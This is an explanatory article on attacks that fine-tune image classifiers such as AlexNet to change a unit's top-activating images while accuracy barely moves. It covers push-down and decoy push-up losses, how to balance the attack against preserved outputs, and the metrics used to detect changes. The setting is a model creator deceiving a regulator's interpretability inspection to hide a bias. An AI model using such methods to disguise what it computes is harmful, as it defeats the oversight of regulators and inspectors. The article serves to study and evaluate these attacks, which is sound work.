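# Manipulating a neuron's top-activating images by fine-tuning while classification accuracy stays almost the same

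## What a unit's top-activating images are and what people infer from them

The top-activating images of a unit in a neural network are the images in a fixed collection to which the unit responds most strongly. Researchers look at them to work out what the unit detects. If the top ten are all photographs of domes, they usually infer that the unit detects domes. The method is popular because it is easy to apply. It requires only a dataset, a way to sort the images by response, and someone to look at them, and some programs now generate written labels from the images automatically. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, showed that someone with access to a network's weights can change a unit's top-activating images by further training, while the network still classifies images almost as accurately as before.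 How much harm this does depends partly on how much an inspector (the person or program that interprets the network) could learn from the images before anyone tampered with them.

### Layers, channels and activations

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each label it can assign. A convolutional neural network computes those scores in layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of numbers, called weights, adjusted during training. The network slides each filter across the layer's input, multiplies the weights by the values underneath at each position, and records the sum of the products in a new grid, called a feature map or *channel*. The channel has large values where the input resembles the filter's pattern. The next layer takes all the channels as its input, so early layers tend to respond to edges, colours and textures,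 and later ones to parts of objects.

The main network in the attack experiments is AlexNet, a small, old convolutional network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published in 2012. It has five convolutional layers, Conv1 to Conv5. Conv5 has 256 channels, and for an ordinary input of 224 by 224 pixels, each channel is a 13 by 13 grid of 169 numbers. AlexNet was trained on images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images held back for testing.

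A *unit* is any component of a network whose response someone interprets on its own. In a convolutional network, a unit is usually a channel. It can also be a single neuron in a later layer that has no spatial grid, or a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of many neurons.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches instead of sliding filters over it, and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. It then passes the tokens through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step moves information between patches and a feed-forward step processes each patch separately. A neuron in the feed-forward step therefore produces one number per patch, and together these numbers serve as a feature map. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, took their transformer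 units from these feed-forward layers. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, likewise treated one hidden dimension of a transformer layer as a channel and pooled its values over all tokens.

To rank images, one needs a single number per image, and a map has many. The *activation* of a unit is that single number. Nanfack and colleagues square every value in the channel's map and add up the squares:

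$$a_j(x) = \sum_{u,v} f_j(x)_{u,v}^2$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f_j(x)$ is the map of channel $j$, and $u$ and $v$ run over the positions in the map. This is the squared norm of the map, but other measures are possible. If one image produces a single value of 13 in an otherwise zero 13-by-13 map, and another produces a value of 1 at all 169 positions, both have an activation of 169. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) uses the mean of the map instead, which scores the evenly filled map 13 times as high as the map with the single peak. So two people can get different top images from the same channel and photographs if they pool the map differently.

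### Ranking a dataset

With the activation fixed, the procedure is short. The inspector picks a *probe set*, meaning the images to run through the network, computes the unit's activation on each one, sorts the images, and keeps the $k$ highest. Those are the *top-activating images*, or top-k. The general name for the procedure is activation maximization over a dataset, since the image at the head of the list solves

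$$x^* \in \arg\max_{x \in D} a_j(x)$$

where $D$ is the probe set. Nanfack and colleagues used the ImageNet training set as $D$ and mostly worked with $k = 10$. Borowski and colleagues drew their images from the 50,000 validation images.

A program creates a *synthetic feature visualization* by starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation. The result may look like nothing a camera could record, whereas every top-k image is an actual image from the probe set.

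*Fine-tuning* means continuing to train a network from its existing weights, often with new data or a new objective. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and pictures with similar content get embeddings that point in similar directions. Nanfack and colleagues therefore use CLIP embeddings as an outside measure to compare the content of a unit's top images before and after an attack.

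### From ten pictures to a meaning

In the unaltered AlexNet, the five highest-ranking images for channel 2 of Conv5 carry the labels mosque, cocktail shaker, stupa (a domed Buddhist monument), teapot and mosque. An inspector would probably think of a rounded body that narrows to a tip. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. These images produce the channel's highest activations on the probe set.
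2. They share a property, the rounded body with a tip.
3. That property is what raises the activation.
4. So the channel detects the property: its activation is high when an image has it and low when an image does not.

Only the ranking is a measurement. The rest is interpretation, and it can go wrong in several ways.

A unit's ten top-activating images share many properties, and the inspector has to decide which one the unit responds to. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top images would mostly show birds, so the inspector could not tell whether it responds to feathers, beaks, claws or a background of blue sky. Because these features occur together in all ten images, the inspector would need a picture of a feather without a bird to tell them apart.

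The last step of the reasoning is the largest, because it goes from a few extreme cases to the unit's whole range of behaviour. Ten images are about 0.0008% of the ImageNet training set. Only about 0.0016% of all pairs of training images include a top-ten image, so two channels could have the same top ten and rank almost everything else in opposite orders. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues note in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) that describing a function completely generally takes more than its extrema. Borowski and colleagues point out that, in practice, a feature that reliably drives a unit to 70% of its maximum may never make the list. Some units are also *polysemantic*, which means that unrelated things activate them strongly, and a short list can easily show only one of those things.

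It is still reasonable to infer what a unit responds to from its top-activating images. When they include a mosque, a teapot and a cocktail shaker, which belong to unrelated classes but have a similar shape, that is evidence that the unit responds to the shape. Experiments with human participants can test how much people can learn about a unit from such images.

### How well top images help people predict a unit

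To test what people learn from a unit's top images, researchers can show them the images and ask how the unit will respond to a picture that is not among them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a corresponding measure, *explanation utility*, as the probability that a person predicts correctly with the explanation minus the probability that they do so without it.

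Borowski and colleagues ran the first such test for the intermediate layers of an image classifier, using Inception V1 (also known as GoogLeNet) trained on ImageNet. In their first experiment, ten people who knew convolutional networks worked through 45 feature maps. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated the map strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Participants were right 92% of the time with natural images as references and 82% of the time with synthetic feature visualizations. Without any references, they stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. The explanation utility of the natural images was therefore around 40 percentage points.

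In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 feature maps, accuracy was nearly the same for the same presentation (91%). It fell to 73% when participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. This drop matters because people inspecting a unit often look only at its top-activating images. Experts did no better than lay people.

These results are the best case by design. The strongly activating photographs that participants had to recognise came from ranks 91 to 110 among 50,000 images, and the alternatives came from the 20 weakest. Distinguishing the two ends of a ranking is much easier than describing the ranking. The paper also reports that the researchers were often surprised when participants picked the right image, and could not explain the choice. A correct prediction therefore does not always mean that anyone has found a property they could name, which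 is what most people who inspect top-activating images want to do.

The 2021 study by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether people understand what causes a unit to activate. If they know which part of an image drives the unit, they should be able to predict the effect of covering that part. The researchers made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and placed a square patch over a different region in each. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. The study divided 323 crowd workers into groups by the kind of reference image they saw, if any. Those who saw natural top images were right 67% of the time, and those who saw no references were right 60% of the time.

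Seven points is a small gain, and simple rules do nearly as well. A rule that always picks the copy with the more visible main object gets 63% without any knowledge of the unit. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored 73% with natural images. The patch had a fixed size and shape, so it could not always cover exactly the part that mattered, and the references might have helped more with a finer intervention. Still, people who could recognise the kind of image a unit responds to were not much better than uninformed people at finding the cause within the image, which is the same problem as in the feathers-and-birds example.

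Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then asked whether bigger and better networks would be easier to interpret. They used the earlier task of choosing between two photographs to test nine models, from GoogLeNet to vision transformers and networks with CLIP training. They tested 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. Accuracy with natural top images was about 80% for all nine models, and neither a larger model nor more training data improved it.

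A slightly harder version of the task gave a more important result for anyone who relies on top images. For two of the models, a ResNet-50 and a version of it with CLIP training, they kept the same reference images but took the new photographs from less extreme parts of the ranking. People's accuracy dropped steeply at the 99th percentile, even though an image there still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the dataset does, and it kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people had understood well in the easy version did not reliably stay understandable in the harder ones.

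The harder task might be unfair if a unit behaved one way at the very top of its activation range and another way below, because the reference images would then show a different behaviour from the one being tested. To check for this, the researchers plotted the distribution of activations for 15 randomly chosen GoogLeNet units. They found a single smooth hump with a thinning tail and no separate peak at the end. This makes a sharp change of behaviour near the top less likely, though the content of the images could still change along a smooth curve. In either case, the top images help an inspector predict which other images will come near the top, but are much less helpful for predicting the rest.

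Experiments of this kind are expensive. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with an automatic score that correlates well with the human results. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary of the group's work, the score predicts how well people will understand a unit from its most and least activating images. A high score therefore means that these extremes are readable, but it doesn't guarantee that they represent everything in between. None of the human experiments included AlexNet, the network in the main attack experiments, so applying their percentages to it takes some extrapolation.

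### The same unit with another probe set

The top-k list depends on the probe set as well as on the network, so it can mislead an inspector even when nobody has changed the weights. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences for the same neuron began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list looked coherent, and each would have led an inspector to a different, confident conclusion about what the neuron detects.

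Neuron 221 was typical. The researchers drew neurons at random, took each one's top ten sentences from one of four datasets, and had two annotators look for a pattern without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or randomly drawn. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets of sentences. Across the four datasets, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Both annotators also found patterns for 82% of random directions in activation space, which are not expected to represent anything in particular. Since arbitrary directions produce shared properties about as often as neurons do, a shared property among a unit's top examples is weak evidence that the unit is dedicated to that property.

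Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be neighbours and therefore alike. The four datasets also occupy separate regions of the space, so the sentences furthest out in one dataset have little in common with those furthest out in another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) instead interprets the result as a sign of subtle polysemanticity, meaning that the neuron responds to several things and each dataset brings out one of them. Both explanations can be true, and under either one the remedy is to use several probe sets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, or one very varied set. However, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), whose experiments used a large mixture of text sources, acknowledges that the illusion could still occur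 if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text.

The BERT figures do not establish how often the apparent meaning of an image channel changes in this way. But a channel's top images still depend on the probe set, because they are by definition the images in that set that activate it most. Some images will always rank highest, even if none of them activates the unit strongly. Zhu and Cangelosi name coverage as a basic limit of picking images from a dataset, since a unit may respond to something that the available photographs do not fully represent. If the probe set contains no X-rays, none can appear in the top ten, however strongly an X-ray would activate the channel.

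Bolukbasi and colleagues got a different list of top-activating images from the same network by changing the dataset, while Nanfack and colleagues fine-tuned the network and kept the dataset the same.

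## How fine-tuning moves images down or up a unit's ranking

In security research, a *threat model* is a set of assumptions about who can do what, and when. In the one that Nanfack and colleagues describe, the person who tampers with the network is its creator, who has the trained weights and the training images. The creator fine-tunes the network to change its units' top-activating images before handing it over. The inspector can run any picture through the altered network and read any activation, but has no copy of the original for comparison.

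Nanfack and colleagues imagine a creator whose network performs well but is unfair, and who must give a regulator access to it before release. The regulator looks at the top-activating images of individual units and might reject the network if those images reveal an objectionable bias. The creator leaves the bias in place and changes which images the regulator will see. Anyone who downloads a trained network without knowing its history runs a similar risk. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) advise particular caution with openly published pretrained models for this reason in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, their study of a score for comparing the layers of neural networks.

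The creator changes the network's weights, not the inspector's pictures. Unlike the better-known kind of adversarial attack, which adds a small disturbance to one picture so that a network misclassifies it, this change affects every picture later run through the network. But the creator has to fine-tune on particular images and cannot know which probe set the inspector will pick. Nanfack and colleagues fine-tuned on the same training images that they had ranked, so the attack works on other pictures only if the change generalises.

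### From heatmaps to image rankings

*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) introduced this kind of attack and named it *adversarial model manipulation*. The attack targeted saliency maps, which are heatmaps marking the parts of a single picture that contributed most to the network's prediction. In the paper's example, a developer has an income-prediction model that relies on race, and fine-tunes it until its explanation no longer highlights race, without removing the bias. A regulator who checks the explanation and the accuracy on held-out data finds nothing wrong.

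Heo and colleagues added a penalty, weighted by λ, to the ordinary classification loss. In their Top-k fooling method, the penalty is the sum of the heatmap's absolute values over the pixels that ranked in the top k per cent before fine-tuning, so training lowers those values. They tested it on three ImageNet classifiers with Grad-CAM, a common method for making heatmaps. By their criterion, it succeeded on 96% to 99.9% of 10,000 validation images. Top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring label is correct, fell by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points.

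One of the attacks in Nanfack and colleagues' paper has nearly the same form as the attack on heatmaps, but it acts on images in a unit's ranking instead of pixels in a heatmap. A heatmap explains one prediction on one picture, whereas people use top-activating images to characterise a unit over a whole dataset.

A ranking is also tied more closely to the network than a heatmap is. Heatmaps of this kind depend on gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the input or an inner value changed slightly. Two networks can give nearly the same answers but have very different gradients. Heo and colleagues tested which pixels one of their altered networks relied on by disturbing pixels in the order of importance given by a heatmap. The original and altered networks' predictions got worse by about the same amount when the order came from the original heatmap. Using the altered heatmap's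 order made predictions worse by less than a random order did. The altered network therefore still relied on much the same pixels as the original, and its new heatmap was wrong.

Fine-tuning can change a unit's ranking only by changing how strongly the unit responds to some images. The later layers take those responses as input, so the network's classifications are likely to change too unless the later weights adapt. The fine-tuning objective therefore needs to account for both the unit's top-activating images and the network's classifications.

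### The combined objective

Nanfack and colleagues fine-tune the network to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\, L_A(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\, L_M(\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, which start at their original values. The *attack loss*, $L_A$, rewards a changed explanation, and the *maintain loss*, $L_M$, penalises departures from the original network's outputs. $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses. With $\alpha = 0$ there is no attack, and Nanfack and colleagues used that setting as a baseline to see what fine-tuning does by itself.

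The maintain loss compares the outputs of the two networks as probabilities. For one image, let $p_c$ be the probability that the original network gives to class $c$, and $q_c$ the probability that the altered network gives to it. The loss is their cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_c p_c \log q_c = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The entropy $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ measures how spread out the original network's class probabilities are for the image, and fine-tuning doesn't change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is zero when the two networks' probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. So the minimum of the maintain loss is the entropy of the original outputs, which is zero only if the original network gave one class a probability of 1.

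Suppose there are only two classes, and the original network gives a picture an 80% chance of being a teapot and a 20% chance of being a cup. If the altered network gives the same probabilities, the maintain loss equals their entropy, 0.50. The loss rises to 0.53 if the altered network gives 70% and 30%, and to 0.54 if it gives 90% and 10%, even if the picture does show a teapot. In that last case, the ordinary classification loss that Heo and colleagues used would have fallen, because it compares the output with the correct label. The maintain loss doesn't use correct labels, so it preserves the original network's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Researchers call training one network to match another's probabilities *distillation*. The choice of loss may not matter much for an attack's success, because Davari and colleagues got similar results with either loss when they manipulated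 a similarity score.

The minimum of the maintain loss is not zero, so its absolute value is a poor measure of how far the outputs have drifted. A better measure is how much the loss has risen since the start of fine-tuning, when the two networks are identical. Nanfack and colleagues report that the loss was very close to its initial value after two passes through the training set.

The maintain loss is at its minimum when fine-tuning begins, so its gradient is zero and, in principle, the first update comes entirely from the attack loss. The maintain loss starts to counteract the attack only after the outputs have changed.

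### Lowering the original top images

The *push-down attack* lowers a unit's activation on the images that originally activated it most. Its loss adds up those activations:

$$L_{\text{down}} = \sum_{j} \sum_{x \in T_j} a_j(x)$$

$T_j$ contains the ten top-activating images of channel $j$ in the original network. The loss is a plain sum of activations because $a_j(x)$, defined earlier, already includes the squaring. In the main experiments, $j$ runs over all the channels of one layer, so the sum has 2,560 terms for Conv5, which has 256 channels.

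Suppose a channel's activations on five images, A to E, are 9, 8, 5, 4 and 2. If the attack targets the top two, the push-down loss is 9 + 8 = 17. If fine-tuning then lowers A to 3 and B to 1.25 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss falls to 4.25, and C and D, which do not appear in the loss, become the new top two. The push-down attack only removes images from the top of the ranking, and the strongest remaining images replace them.

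In a real dataset, the images just outside a unit's top ten probably look much like the ones inside it, since Borowski and colleagues' participants could usually recognise images from around rank 100. If fine-tuning lowered only the ten targets, similar images would probably replace them, and the inspector could reach the same conclusion as before. For the unit's apparent meaning to change, the drop has to spread to other images with the same property.

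The push-down loss contains no term for those other images, but training is likely to lower some of their activations too, because a convolutional filter responds to small patches of its input. When training lowers the sum of squared responses, it moves the filter away from the patches in the target images, most strongly from those the filter responds to most. Any other image with similar patches then loses activation too. Nanfack and colleagues looked for this effect on validation images, which were not used in the fine-tuning.

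### Raising decoy images

In the *push-up attack*, the creator chooses what the inspector will see. Nanfack and colleagues took 100 random images of goldfish as *decoy images* and tried to place them at the top of every channel in a layer. The loss compares each decoy $d$ in the decoy set $G$ with each image $x$ outside it:

$$L_{\text{up}} = \sum_{j} \sum_{d \in G} \sum_{x \notin G} \left[\, a_j(x) - a_j(d) \,\right]_+$$

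The brackets with the plus sign denote a hinge function, which keeps a positive difference and replaces a negative one with zero. A pair of images adds the difference between their activations to the loss if the other image has a higher activation than the decoy, and adds nothing otherwise.

In the five-image example, let E be the decoy, with an activation of 2. The other four images have activations higher by 7, 6, 3 and 2, so the push-up loss is 18. If E rises from 2 to 3, all four gaps shrink and the loss falls by 4. If A falls from 9 to 8 instead, only one gap shrinks and the loss falls by 1. The gradient is therefore largest on the decoys, particularly while many images are above them. When E reaches 6, only A and B are above it, and the loss is 3 + 2 = 5. The loss reaches zero when E matches A's activation of 9.

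For Conv5, with 256 channels, 100 decoys and about 1.28 million training images, the full sum has roughly 33 billion comparisons, far too many to evaluate at every step. The loss is also stricter than the creator needs. Ten goldfish can fill a top-ten list, but the loss stays positive until all 100 decoys score at least as high as every other image. The push-up loss can therefore be clearly positive even when the top ten images are all goldfish.

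### How the losses can fall while the list stays the same

Both losses depend on the size of the activations, but the inspector's list depends only on their order, so an attack loss can fall a lot without changing the list. The table shows five versions of the example channel.

| Version of the channel | Activations of A, B, C, D and decoy E | Push-down loss (targets A and B) | Push-up loss | Top two |
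|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, 8, 5, 4, 2 | 17 | 18 | A, B |
| All filter weights halved | 2.25, 2, 1.25, 1, 0.5 | 4.25 | 4.5 | A, B |
| A and B lowered | 3, 1.25, 5, 4, 2 | 4.25 | 6 | C, D |
| Decoy raised | 9, 8, 5, 4, 10 | 17 | 0 | E, A |
| All filter weights set to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | five-way tie |

Halving a channel's filter weights and bias halves every value in its map. The activation is a sum of squares, so it falls to a quarter, as do both losses, but the order of the images stays the same. Selectively lowering the activations of A and B gives the same push-down loss of 4.25 but replaces both top images. The loss alone therefore doesn't show whether the top images have changed.

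The shrinkage need not affect the network's output either. AlexNet replaces the negative values in a map with zero before passing it to the next layer, and halving the map before or after that step gives the same result. If the next layer doubles the weights it applies to the halved channel, its output is unchanged. The maintain loss then stays at its minimum while the attack loss falls by three quarters. The same rescaling works for every channel of a layer at once and with any positive factor, so the combined objective can get arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value while every top-activating image stays in place.

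Fine-tuning need not shrink all activations equally. Training moves the filter away from the patches in the target images, so those images should tend to lose more activation than others. A push-down attack may well combine some overall shrinkage with a real change of order, and one can tell how much of each occurred only by checking the ranking.

Shrinking the activations without changing their order also lowers the push-up loss, but the loss reaches zero only when every decoy activates the channel at least as strongly as every other image. This happens either when the decoys rank at the top, as intended, or when all the activations are equal, as in a channel that outputs zero for every image.

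Two channels could also swap roles. If the next layer's weights were swapped to match, the network's outputs would stay the same, but each channel would have the other's top images. Nanfack and colleagues call this possibility the *whack-a-mole problem*, and they checked their results for it.

### Why a single channel is easier to attack than a layer

If the attack targets only one channel, setting that channel's weights to zero brings the push-down loss to exactly zero. When Nanfack and colleagues masked one channel in this way, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The other channels in the layer still carried nearly all the information that the later layers used.

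Deleting a channel would be a clumsy way to deceive an inspector, who would find that its activation is zero on every image and that it has no meaningful top ten. A push-down attack on a single channel by fine-tuning replaced all of the channel's top images and lowered accuracy by only 0.04 points, so it was both less obvious than deletion and less damaging to accuracy. But attacking a single channel is a weak test when the network can do without that channel, so most of the experiments attack all the channels of a layer at once.

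Zeroing does not work on a whole layer. If all 256 channels of Conv5 gave zero, the later layers would receive the same input for every image, so the network would always predict the same class. Its accuracy on the ImageNet validation set, which has 1,000 equally sized classes, would be 0.1%. The maintain loss would be very high, so the combined objective rules this solution out unless $\alpha$ is extremely close to 1.

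Nanfack and colleagues conclude that the attack on all channels has no trivial solution. They are right about zeroing the channels, but rescaling them does satisfy the objective. Channels shrunk to a thousandth of their size still carry all their information, and the next layer can enlarge them again. Rescaling doesn't deceive the inspector, though, because it leaves the order of the images within each channel unchanged. A successful attack on a layer has to reorder the images within many channels and still leave the later layers enough information to classify them.

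### How the balance between the losses follows the accuracy

The value of $\alpha$ is hard to choose in advance because the two losses are on different scales. With 1,000 classes, the minimum of the maintain loss is at most about 6.9 per image, the natural logarithm of 1,000. The attack loss, as written, sums squared map values over thousands of pairs of channels and images, and its size varies between layers and during training. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 therefore does not make the attack a tenth of the total, and a fixed $\alpha$ could ruin accuracy when one layer is attacked but achieve very little in another.

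Nanfack and colleagues adapted a solution from Davari and colleagues, who had faced the same problem with centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA scores how similarly two layers represent the same inputs, from 0 to 1, and researchers often summarise a network with a grid of these scores for all pairs of layers. Davari and colleagues fine-tuned networks to make the grid match a target of their choice, using a distillation loss to preserve the outputs and a weight λ on the loss for matching the target. At every step, they multiplied λ by 0.8 if validation accuracy had dropped by more than a set threshold, and divided it by 0.8 otherwise. They made the grid resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot while keeping accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, within 0.6 points of the original 85.9%.

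Nanfack and colleagues start with $\alpha = 0.1$, halve it when the loss in accuracy exceeds 0.5 percentage points, and double it when the loss is below 0.1 points. Between these thresholds, they leave it unchanged. For the push-down attack on Conv2, they start at 0.01 instead because the results were more stable. Fine-tuning takes two passes through the training set in batches of 256 images, or about 10,000 updates, with a small learning rate of 0.00001. The 2023 preprint that gives these settings does not specify how often they adjust $\alpha$ or which images they use to measure accuracy.

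The attack loss and the maintain loss start with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, a ratio of 1 to 9. Halving $\alpha$ once makes the ratio 1 to 19, and doubling it once makes the ratio 1 to 4. Four doublings in a row would raise $\alpha$ to 1.6 and make the maintain loss's weight negative, so fine-tuning would push the outputs away from the original ones. The rule therefore works only if $\alpha$ has an upper limit or accuracy drops by at least 0.1 points before that happens.

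The rule adjusts the strength of the attack according to how much accuracy the network has lost. If the network has lost almost none, the rule strengthens the attack until accuracy falls by some of the permitted amount, and if the network has lost too much, the rule weakens the attack. The small drops in accuracy in the results, nearly all under half a point, therefore partly reflect a limit that the researchers chose. The experiments tested how far a unit's top-activating images could change within that limit.

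## How to measure whether a unit's apparent meaning has changed

After an attack, a unit's ten top-activating images may be different photographs, they may show different things, and the unit may respond differently to images in general. These changes don't always happen together. If ten new photographs of domes replace the old ones, an inspector would still conclude that the unit detects domes. If the same ten domes stay at the top while the other million or so images are reordered, an inspector who looks only at the top ten would see no change, even though the unit now behaves very differently.

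Nanfack and colleagues compared the unit's top-activating images by eye before and after fine-tuning. They measured the change in the images' content with the CLIP-δ score, and the change in the unit's general behaviour with a rank correlation, Kendall-τ. All these comparisons need the original network, so researchers can use them to evaluate an attack, but an inspector who has only the altered network cannot use them.

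### Kendall-τ and the order of all the images

Kendall-τ compares two rankings of the same images, one pair of images at a time. A pair keeps its order if the same image has the higher activation before and after fine-tuning. Otherwise it swaps. If $C$ pairs keep their order and $D$ pairs swap, then for $n$ images

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The denominator is the number of pairs. τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and around 0 for unrelated rankings.

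Suppose a channel ranks five images A, B, C, D, E, and fine-tuning moves A from first place to last. This reverses the order of the four pairs that include A and leaves the other six unchanged, so τ is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. The share of reversed pairs, (1 − τ)/2, is easier to picture than τ and is 40% here. A τ of 0.5 means that a quarter of the pairs have reversed.

τ depends only on the order of the activations, so it stays at 1 if fine-tuning shrinks all of a channel's activations by the same factor, whereas the attack losses change.

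In the example, A belongs to four of the ten pairs, but the top ten images in a ranking of 1,000 belong to only about 2% of the pairs. The top of a long ranking therefore hardly affects τ, as these invented cases show.

| Change to a ranking of 1,000 images | Original top ten still in the top ten | Swapped pairs (of 499,500) | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations halve | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| The top ten trade places with the next ten | 0 | 100 | 0.9996 |
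| The top ten move to the bottom | 0 | 9,900 | 0.96 |
| The top ten stay, and the other 990 reverse their order | 10 | 489,555 | −0.96 |

τ can still be 0.96 when every image in the top-activating list has been replaced, even if the original images fall to the bottom of the ranking. With the 1.28 million images of the ImageNet training set, it would be 0.99997. τ can also be −0.96 when the list hasn't changed. Detecting a change in the list therefore requires comparing the top-activating images directly before and after fine-tuning.

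When τ is well below 1, many images outside the top ten must have moved too, and we can calculate the minimum share that did. If we delete images from both rankings until the rest are in the same order, every swapped pair must have contained at least one deleted image. Deleting a share $f$ of the images removes a share $1-(1-f)^2$ of the pairs, which must be at least the share that swapped. Channel 2 of Conv5, the one with the mosques and the teapot, had a τ of 0.575 after the push-down attack. About 21% of its pairs swapped, so at least 11% of the images must have moved relative to the rest. Nanfack and colleagues call this τ relatively high and infer that probably only a subset of images moved, which may be right, but the subset was large.

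Every swapped pair lowers τ by the same amount, whether the two images' activations were close or far apart. Most images have activations near the middle of a unit's range, where a tiny change can swap many pairs without affecting anything an inspector would notice. This effect seems small in practice, since fine-tuning AlexNet without an attack gave an average τ of 0.969, which means about 1.6% of pairs were swapped.

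Ties are a more awkward problem because the published definition of the score has no rule for them. If someone measures a channel after AlexNet has set its negative values to zero, its activation is exactly zero on any image that never drives it above zero. Two such images are tied, so they have no order to swap. Suppose that, after an attack, 950 of 1,000 images have zero activation and the 50 highest keep their original order. No pair has swapped, but the formula above gives a τ of 0.10, and a common version that adjusts for ties gives 0.31. Converting 0.10 into a share of swapped pairs would wrongly give 45%. The push-down attack drives activations towards zero and could create such ties, so a low τ might mean that the channel responds to fewer images rather than to different ones.

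### CLIP-δ and the content of the top images

CLIP-δ compares the old and new top images by their CLIP embeddings. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Let $S(A,B)$ be the average of this similarity over all pairs with one image from list $A$ and one from list $B$. Let $T_j$ be the top images of channel $j$ in the original network and $T'_j$ its top images in the altered one. For a layer with $J$ channels,

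$$\text{CLIP-}\delta_j = \frac{S(T_j,T_j) - S(T_j,T'_j)}{\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{p \neq j} S(T_j,T_p)}$$

The numerator is how much the old images resemble each other minus how much the new images resemble the old ones. The denominator is the average similarity between this channel's old images and those of the other channels in the layer, so the ratio measures the drop in similarity relative to how alike the top images of different channels usually are.

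Suppose a channel's old top images have an average similarity of 0.80 to each other and 0.60 to the top images of other channels. After the attack, the new top images have an average similarity of 0.65 to the old ones, so CLIP-δ is (0.80 − 0.65)/0.60 = 0.25. If the new images resembled the old ones no more than another channel's images do, the score would be (0.80 − 0.60)/0.60 = 0.33, so 0.25 is a substantial change.

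This upper value differs between channels. If the old images had a similarity of only 0.63 to each other, the same complete change would give a score of 0.05. CLIP-δ can therefore be low either because the new images resemble the old ones or because the old ones had low CLIP similarity to each other. The second explanation is especially plausible in early layers, since edges and colours occur in pictures of almost anything. Nanfack and colleagues found that in some channels of Conv3 and Conv4, all five highest-ranked images had changed although CLIP-δ was low.

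A small positive CLIP-δ may also occur without any change in content. The definition compares the old list of ten images with itself. If this includes comparing each image with itself, 10 of the 100 comparisons have a similarity of exactly 1. Suppose different images in the old list have an average similarity of 0.70. The list's similarity to itself is then 0.73. Replacing all ten images with new ones whose average similarity to the old ones is also 0.70 would give a CLIP-δ of (0.73 − 0.70)/0.60 = 0.05. The average scores for Conv1 and Conv2 after the push-down attack, 0.043 and 0.056, are about this size.

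CLIP-δ also depends on which pictures CLIP embeds close together. CLIP was trained on captions, which usually mention the main object or the scene, and it embeds the whole picture, whereas a channel may respond to a texture in one corner. If fine-tuning replaces a channel's top images with others from the same class, their embeddings will usually be close to the old ones and the score will be low. Nanfack and colleagues observed this in channels that kept some of their classes. A low score is often appropriate in such cases, because an inspector would probably reach the same conclusion from either list. But if a channel changed from responding to feathers to responding to beaks, both lists would show birds, and CLIP-δ could miss the change.

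The score can also differ from human judgment. Before the push-up attack, the six highest-ranked images for channel 170 of Conv5 were four peacocks, a bell pepper and a tree frog. Afterwards they were five goldfish and a peacock. Most people would call that a large change, but CLIP-δ was only 0.070.

Content and order can also change by very different amounts. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) used the same two scores to evaluate a later attack. The attack changed content more on Conv5, with a high average CLIP-δ of 0.364, than on Conv4, where it was 0.282. But it changed order much less on Conv5, where τ averaged 0.746, than on Conv4, where τ was −0.276 and about 64% of the pairs had swapped.

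### The whack-a-mole problem

Suppose an attack removes the domes from channel 2's top images, and domes then appear in channel 47's top images. Channel 2 would have a low τ and a high CLIP-δ, but the layer would still have a channel that seems to detect domes. This is called the *whack-a-mole problem*, after the arcade game. Scores that compare each channel only with itself before the attack can't distinguish a role that moved to another channel from one that the layer lost.

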